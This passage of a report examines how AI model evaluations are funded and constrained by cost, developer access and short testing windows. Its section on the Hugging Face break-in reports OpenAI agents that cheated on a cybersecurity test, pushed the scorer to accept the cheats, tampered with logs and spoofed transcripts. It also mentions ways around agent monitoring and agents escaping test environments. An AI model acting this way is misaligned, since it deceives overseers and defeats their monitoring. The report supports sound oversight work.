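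The public computers are useful for testing open-weight models and for experiments that involve training. They can't run GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the developers haven't released those models' weights. AISI relies on developers for access to closed models, and several provide it before release. AISI lists this access among its resources but doesn't say whether the tokens are free. Another government therefore can't assume that £66 million would buy it the same amount of testing.

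The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress allocated it $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to a letter from House members published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Proposals for a larger budget vary widely:

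| Annual amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the loan |
| $20 million | Amount in a House bill that would establish CAISI in law |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal centre |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a centre that could do everything the government has asked of it |
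| About $100 million | The House bill's sponsor's estimate of what CAISI needs |

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the bill's $20 million to $100 million but withdrew it, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026. He said it wasn't yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI would need.

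Most of the money would go to staff. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so CAISI's whole $15 million would pay for only about 43. IFP sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and outside contracts and grants at 10%. Computing would therefore get about $5.7 million of the $84 million, enough to run about 66 models on MirrorCode at the $86,000 per model estimated earlier.

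The $84 million could still be too low. IFP assumes most tests will last many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. FrontierMath's hardest tier didn't last that long, and METR has had to keep building longer tasks. If CAISI's tests become outdated as quickly, much of the $24.6 million that IFP budgets for developing evaluations and standards will be a permanent expense.

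A larger budget wouldn't solve the hiring problem by itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more at private companies. IFP based its staff estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington in 2025, and says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that.

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, buys some of its expertise from independent evaluators. It contracts METR for technical assistance in assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and it consulted Epoch AI in 2026. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income. The EU also puts some of the cost on developers. Those that sign its code of practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT.

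In August 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using private prompts. The test ran inside a *secure enclave*, a locked computing environment that hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the institute. MINT reports that the enclave added less than 5% to the computing, and that most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

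### Independent evaluators

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, almost five times what it had sought a few months earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had suggested about $5 million for each of three areas of research in 2026. METR's first large grant, in October 2024, was about $17 million from a group of donors, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR plans to use the new money for capability research, tests of monitoring systems, risk assessments and investigations like the one it did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so the $71 million isn't directly comparable with AISI's annual budget.

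METR's supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI. It now refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. In an older post, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Developers also give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

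The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for independent audits of AI companies, has a similar policy of taking no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives. It does accept API credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who launched AVERI in January 2026, said it received no compensation for testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff over two years, according to AllMind's summary of a *Fortune* article. The target works out at about $464,000 per person per year.

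Epoch AI combines donations with paid work. In October 2026 it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. A separate grant in July gave it $600,000 for computing, enough to run about seven models on MirrorCode. When it works for AI companies, it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise the client. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, gives the same reason for charging developers. It offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies.

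These policies protect against different problems. METR and AVERI refuse cash so that developers can't use it to influence them, but their donors then pay for work that helps some of the world's richest companies. In autumn 2026, for example, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. At $350,000 a year each, their time cost about $40,000. OpenAI learned of several ways around its monitoring, and METR's donors paid for METR's share of the work. If METR had charged OpenAI, the donors could have spent that money elsewhere, but OpenAI would have become a customer that METR might not want to lose.

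### Academics on subscriptions

University researchers often have neither large grants nor donated credits, and some run evaluations on monthly subscriptions. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) used the providers' coding plans, at roughly $220 a month each, to test GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on *FutureSim*, a benchmark that replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day while an agent forecasts 330 events and revises its predictions. They estimate that the same experiments could have cost ten times as much through the API.

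A rough calculation makes this plausible. GPT-5.5 took 3,700 turns in one run and used 12.4 million tokens, not counting repeats. Suppose each turn also resends an average of 100,000 tokens from the cache, and 10% of the new tokens are output. At GPT-6.2 Astra's November 2026 prices, the run would cost:

- Cached input: 370 million tokens at $0.40 per million cost $148.
- New input: 11.2 million tokens at $8 per million cost about $89.
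- Output: 1.2 million tokens at $40 per million cost about $50.

The total is about $287, which is more than a month's subscription. The tenfold estimate would be right if the team got about eight such runs out of one month's subscription.

Goel and colleagues paid by the token for two cheaper models, at about $50 per run for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 for Qwen3.6 Plus. The judge model cost up to another $50 per run, which could double the cost of testing DeepSeek. The search tool also needed a GPU. Anyone repeating the study would therefore need to budget for these expenses as well as the subscriptions.

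Subscriptions also have usage limits, which can affect the research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project that used $200 plans from two providers and did most of its work with OpenAI's models because OpenAI's plan allowed more usage. In an evaluation, a limit like that could leave one model with fewer runs than another. Some researchers can't use subscriptions and must pay API prices because of their institution's rules or the need for privacy.

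### Credits, access and shared donors

In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) describes AVERI's case for outside evaluators as the view that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". But an outside evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

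Credits are the easier form of help to replace. If METR tested 20 models a year at the $10,000 each assumed earlier, the tokens would cost $200,000 at list price, or about 1% of the $15 million it sought for 2026. The same bill would be about 5% of the $3.75 million AVERI had raised for each of its first two years. METR's research and engineering may use far more tokens than its evaluations, but with $71 million in commitments, it could probably pay for the evaluations.

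Donors cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Developers can also limit what an evaluator examines. MINT reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation that left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. AVERI gave Google its findings on Gemini in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. This is weak evidence of developer pressure, because the pilot was meant to test the enclave.

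Evaluators also share donors. Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts, and it also supports AVERI. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported both Epoch AI and METR. If one of these donors changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose funding at once.

A donor can also influence which risks get tested. In a request for proposals that has since closed, Coefficient Giving offered to fund benchmarks only if they tested agents for abilities relevant to global catastrophes, such as hacking or automating AI research. A group that wanted to measure how often models give bad medical advice would have needed another funder. The UK and US institutes had already used two benchmarks that Coefficient Giving funded in an earlier round to test models before release.

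Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most, but it would also profit when the companies it evaluates do well.

The evaluators' main defence is that they control what they publish. Epoch AI looks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data access. METR says it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated version that covered changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. METR also promised another update if the final report differed in a way that affected its opinions.

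METR's record suggests that critical findings don't automatically end access. In March 2026, METR published weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. It still tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn. This is reassuring about what happens after METR finds a problem, but it can't show whether METR avoids some questions to protect the relationship, or whether developers turn away evaluators they expect to be more hostile.

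METR has also argued that people expected too much of its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that its tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots, not audits, and that it had never meant to claim it provided meaningful oversight. That was a fair answer about the early tests, but it is less convincing now that METR reviews companies' risk reports and investigates their incidents, because the public has little else to rely on.

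### Other ways to pay

Financial auditing is the usual example of the risk in letting companies pay for their own checks. A company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. An Illinois law will set up a similar arrangement for AI from January 2028, requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. AVERI endorsed the law, although Brundage has warned against drifting into a system with weak standards and funding from the audited companies.

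Proposals for paying evaluators differ mainly in who provides the money and who chooses the evaluator:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer commissions an audit | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants to be rehired |
| Fee set by a regulator | The developer | The regulator | A flat fee is hardest on small developers |
| Pooled industry levy | All large developers | Whoever manages the pool | Developers may try to control the pool |
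| Public funding | Taxpayers | The government | Budgets and political priorities change |
| Mandatory free access | The developer, in tokens | Depends on the law | It doesn't pay the evaluator's staff |

Brundage has suggested both a pool of industry money and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Under that rule, a regulator could assign the evaluator and bill the developer. The evaluator would then have less reason to please the developer, though it would still need to please the regulator.

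A levy and a fixed fee could raise the same amount from very different companies. Suppose the large developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion and release 50 models a year. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $100 million, the amount Obernolte thinks CAISI needs, and so would a fee of $2 million per model. For two invented developers, the bills would be:

| Developer | Levy of 0.1% | Fee of $2 million per model | Fee as a share of revenue |
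|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in revenue, six models | $50 million | $12 million | 0.02% |
| $500 million in revenue, two models | $500,000 | $4 million | 0.8% |

The fee follows the amount of testing more closely, so a company that released four models in seven weeks would pay for four evaluations. But the fee would take a much larger share of the small developer's revenue and encourage developers to describe new models as minor updates that don't need a test. A levy avoids both problems and gives evaluators a steady income that they can use to build tests before the models arrive.

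Lawmakers have focused more on who may do the testing than on who pays for it. In July 2026, six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department (Reuters, 2026). The Washington Examiner piece supports licensing private verifiers over only giving CAISI more money, because the necessary tests don't exist yet and the science has to develop quickly. That is a good reason to have several organisations working on tests, but they would all need funding. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient accredited auditor.

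A publicly funded evaluator doesn't have the developer as a customer, but it is exposed to politics. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026) described concerns about CAISI's independence. CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and a larger budget wouldn't fix either problem. IFP also supports a foundation that would let companies and philanthropists contribute to NIST's work, including CAISI's. The foundation would bring in money and flexibility, but it would need rules on company donations like the ones METR and AVERI have.

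Mandatory free access would deal with a dependence on AI companies that evaluators can't end by spending more. It would save them little money, since computing makes up about 7% of IFP's $84 million budget. The access would have to cover more than an ordinary API account. Coefficient Giving warns that stricter security at AI companies will make outside access harder, and secure enclaves take time and legal work to set up.

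The law would also need to specify how much usage a developer must provide. A developer that offered 50 million tokens per attempt could say it had given free access, even though that limit would probably cut off most runs on AISI's hardest simulated network.

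## Judging what was left untested

Published evaluation results cover only the tests that someone could afford and had permission to run. Readers can often work out what is missing, because most cuts show up in the scores, the tables or the description of the method.

### Signs of a missing test

| What the evaluator cut | Sign in the published results | What the reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
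| Models | Blank cells, or competitors that are a generation old | That the top scorer is the best available |
| Tasks | "Mini", "lite" or "subset" in the benchmark's name, or fewer tasks than the official count | How the model would score on the full benchmark |
| Repeated runs | No number of runs, or scores that all equal a whole number of tasks | How much the score would change on a second attempt |
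| Tokens | No token budget, or many runs that ended at the limit | That the model can't do the tasks it failed |
| Human baselines | "Expert-level" with no number of experts, or task lengths described as estimates | How the model compares with people |
| Retest of the final version | "Early checkpoint", or test dates well before the release | What the released model can do |

If a benchmark grades tasks pass or fail, with no partial credit, a score can reveal that tasks were left out or that several runs were averaged. On a 50-task benchmark each task is worth 2 points, so one complete run can score 58% or 60% but not 58.3%. That score matches 28 of 48 tasks, which suggests that two are missing, although an average over several runs could give the same number. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Claude Opus 4.1's two scores on CORE-Bench Hard, 51.11% and 42.22%, match 23 and 19 of 45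 papers, as expected from single runs.

A reader can also estimate an unreported token budget from the cost. If one pass through 100 agent tasks cost $50, the average run cost 50 cents, which buys about 500,000 tokens at $1 per million. That is too little by AISI's rule of thumb, even for tasks that take a person an hour.

Some cuts are much harder to see, such as using only one scaffold or never checking the automatic grades. HAL's top agent on CORE-Bench Hard scored 77.8% by automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grades, a difference of about eight tasks. The same model had done much worse with the scaffold the team used before. Princeton University now considers the benchmark solved. Someone who saw only the automatic score would have thought more than a fifth of the tasks were still too hard.

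### Why the Holistic Agent Leaderboard stopped adding models

A gap in the results doesn't prove that money ran out. Princeton University paused HAL because, according to its notice, the team is "currently focusing on measuring reliability in AI agents", and the notice doesn't mention cost.

Cost may still have played a part. Running every task eight times on one model costs about as much as testing eight models once each, so a team with a fixed budget that wants to measure reliability has to test fewer models. Whatever the reason, the leading agents on HAL's front page all use models from 2025, so a buyer can't use the site to find out which agent is best today.

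Free credits can also make some developers' models easier to include than others'. According to HAL's acknowledgments, OpenAI and Google gave the team free credits to evaluate their models, but Anthropic isn't listed as a donor of credits. The combination that HAL left out because it would have cost $20,000 used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, though that model's high price could explain the omission by itself.

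### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, testers told Axios that some of them had only days to study a model before its release, when they used to have weeks. They said researchers often shared a single access point with other testers and reached its usage limit before they could run a large evaluation. They also said tests that accurately measure hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build, partly because bigger tests need more computing. Axios doesn't say how many testers raised these problems, so their accounts don't show how common the problems are.

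A shared usage limit can matter more than the price of tokens. Suppose a developer allows 2 million tokens a minute and four testers share them equally. One of them wants to run AISI's 78 narrow cyber tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt:

| Plan | Maximum tokens | Maximum cost at $1 per million | Time at 500,000 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 3.9 billion | $3,900 | 5.4 days |
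| Ten attempts at each task | 39 billion | $39,000 | 54 days |

A tester with one week of access can be sure of finishing only the first plan, even with $39,000 to spend. Early successes would shorten both plans, but probably not enough to fit the second into a week. More money would help only if the developer raised the limit.

Long tasks create a similar problem even without a usage limit. MirrorCode allows seven days per attempt, so a tester with three days can't give an agent the full time, however many attempts run in parallel. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. Three days would be enough for one run of that length, but not for a second if the first reveals a fault in the setup.

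### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before. According to the report, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice for more data and experiments.

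METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on the work. In an October 2026 proposal, it estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would have cost more than $10 million. That is at least 25 times the money over about ten times as many days, so the longer investigation would also have used more computing per day.

The tokens cost far more than the investigators' time. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators received no payment, but at $350,000 a year each, six days of three people's time would cost about $24,000. It also reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds per message, so they could cover that much material only by having AI models do most of the reading.

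The investigation was short but produced detailed findings. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, reports that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat on their cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

But it left important questions open:

- It couldn't establish how the behaviour had arisen in training, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave that out.
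- It covered a limited period. Redwood Research gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident itself as 7 to 13 July. The findings can't rule out similar behaviour at other times.
- It couldn't take the records at face value. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Any fakes that the investigators missed would make the true share higher.

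A budget of $10 million would have paid for more analysis and experiments, but it wouldn't have changed the agreed scope. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. Both require the developer's cooperation.

Money would become a serious limit if METR investigated many incidents this way. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Investigating all of them at $10 million each would cost $440 million. The $71 million METR raised in 2026 would pay for seven. METR proposes deep investigations only for the worst cases.

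### Whether money is the limit

Most evaluations are cheap for the companies that build the models. This table compares some of the costs from earlier sections with the revenue of a developer just large enough to fall under the Illinois audit law, and with a training run at the top of the $50 million to $100 million range in the Hugging Face survey:

| Evaluation | Cost | Share of $500 million in annual revenue | Share of a $100 million training run |
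|---|---|---|---|
| One broad suite | $6,000 | 0.001% | 0.006% |
| One model on MirrorCode | $86,000 | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| Matrix of 50 suite runs | $180,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Credits for the six-day investigation | $400,000 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Two-month investigation | $10 million | 2% | 10% |

Only the two-month investigation is a large expense here, and it would be 0.02% of a developer's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion. If a company of that size leaves out a $6,000 test, the price is probably not the reason.

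Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than the testing itself. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $960 million a week. Postponing one model puts only part of that at risk, since customers keep paying for the existing ones, but even 1% of a week's revenue is $9.6 million. Evaluators' budgets don't include this cost, but it gives developers a strong reason to keep testing windows short.

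Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream" of developers giving access voluntarily. He said this means evaluators "have to stay on their good side". The developer controlled both the usage limits and the restricted scope of the Hugging Face investigation, which fits this view.

Access has improved since then, but developers still set the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. The six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements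 but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Even when an evaluator has close access, the public may not see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. A larger budget for METR wouldn't remove that concern.

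Chan's explanation is less convincing for expensive benchmarks. Even if every developer cooperated fully, evaluators would still have to pay for unpublished software flaws and for experts to set baselines.

Staff time is another limit. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement describing METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. The tasks it lists are building benchmarks, reading and answering developers' safety claims, running the evaluations that companies and governments request, and developing the science of risk assessment. Nearly all of this work needs skilled people. At $350,000 a year each, $10 million would pay for about 28 of them for one year, if an evaluator could find them. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, which probably excludes many of the people who know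 its systems best.

Tests can also miss problems because they are run at the wrong time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone can't assess. Spending ten times as much on testing the finished model would not have solved either problem. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends continuous assessment inside companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

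Some questions have no reliable test yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers haven't agreed on how to test whether stronger AI systems would try to weaken human control or take it over. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Chan writes that models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Running a benchmark more times would narrow the margin of error around its score without making it clearer what the score means.

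If an independent evaluator received $10 million, it could soon pay for more repeated runs, larger token budgets, human baselines and expert grading. Given a year, it could also hire staff and build harder tasks. It couldn't buy an earlier checkpoint, a longer testing window or permission to publish. It could fund research into better methods, but nobody knows how long that would take or whether it would succeed.

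Extra resources would also do little good if nobody acted on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators' findings have little influence on development decisions. A reader should therefore check whether the developer has said which results would make it delay a release or change its safeguards.

### What evaluators should disclose

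METR already publishes some of the information readers need. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) stated at the top that it was "relatively lightweight" and relied on a single internal document. It also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions. In the heavily redacted assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

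For an evaluation that produces scores, the evaluator should publish:

- The exact model version, reasoning effort and scaffold, the dates of the tests, and whether anyone retested the released version.
- The tokens used, split into input, cached input and output, and the dollars spent, at list price or the price paid.
- The budget per task in tokens, time or steps, and the share of runs that reached it.
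- The number of tasks, the official total, and the number of runs per task.
- The uncertainty in each score, and whether it covers the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs.
- Any tests that the evaluator planned but dropped, with the reason for each.
- Who paid, who supplied free credits, and whether the developer could limit the scope, redact findings or stop publication.
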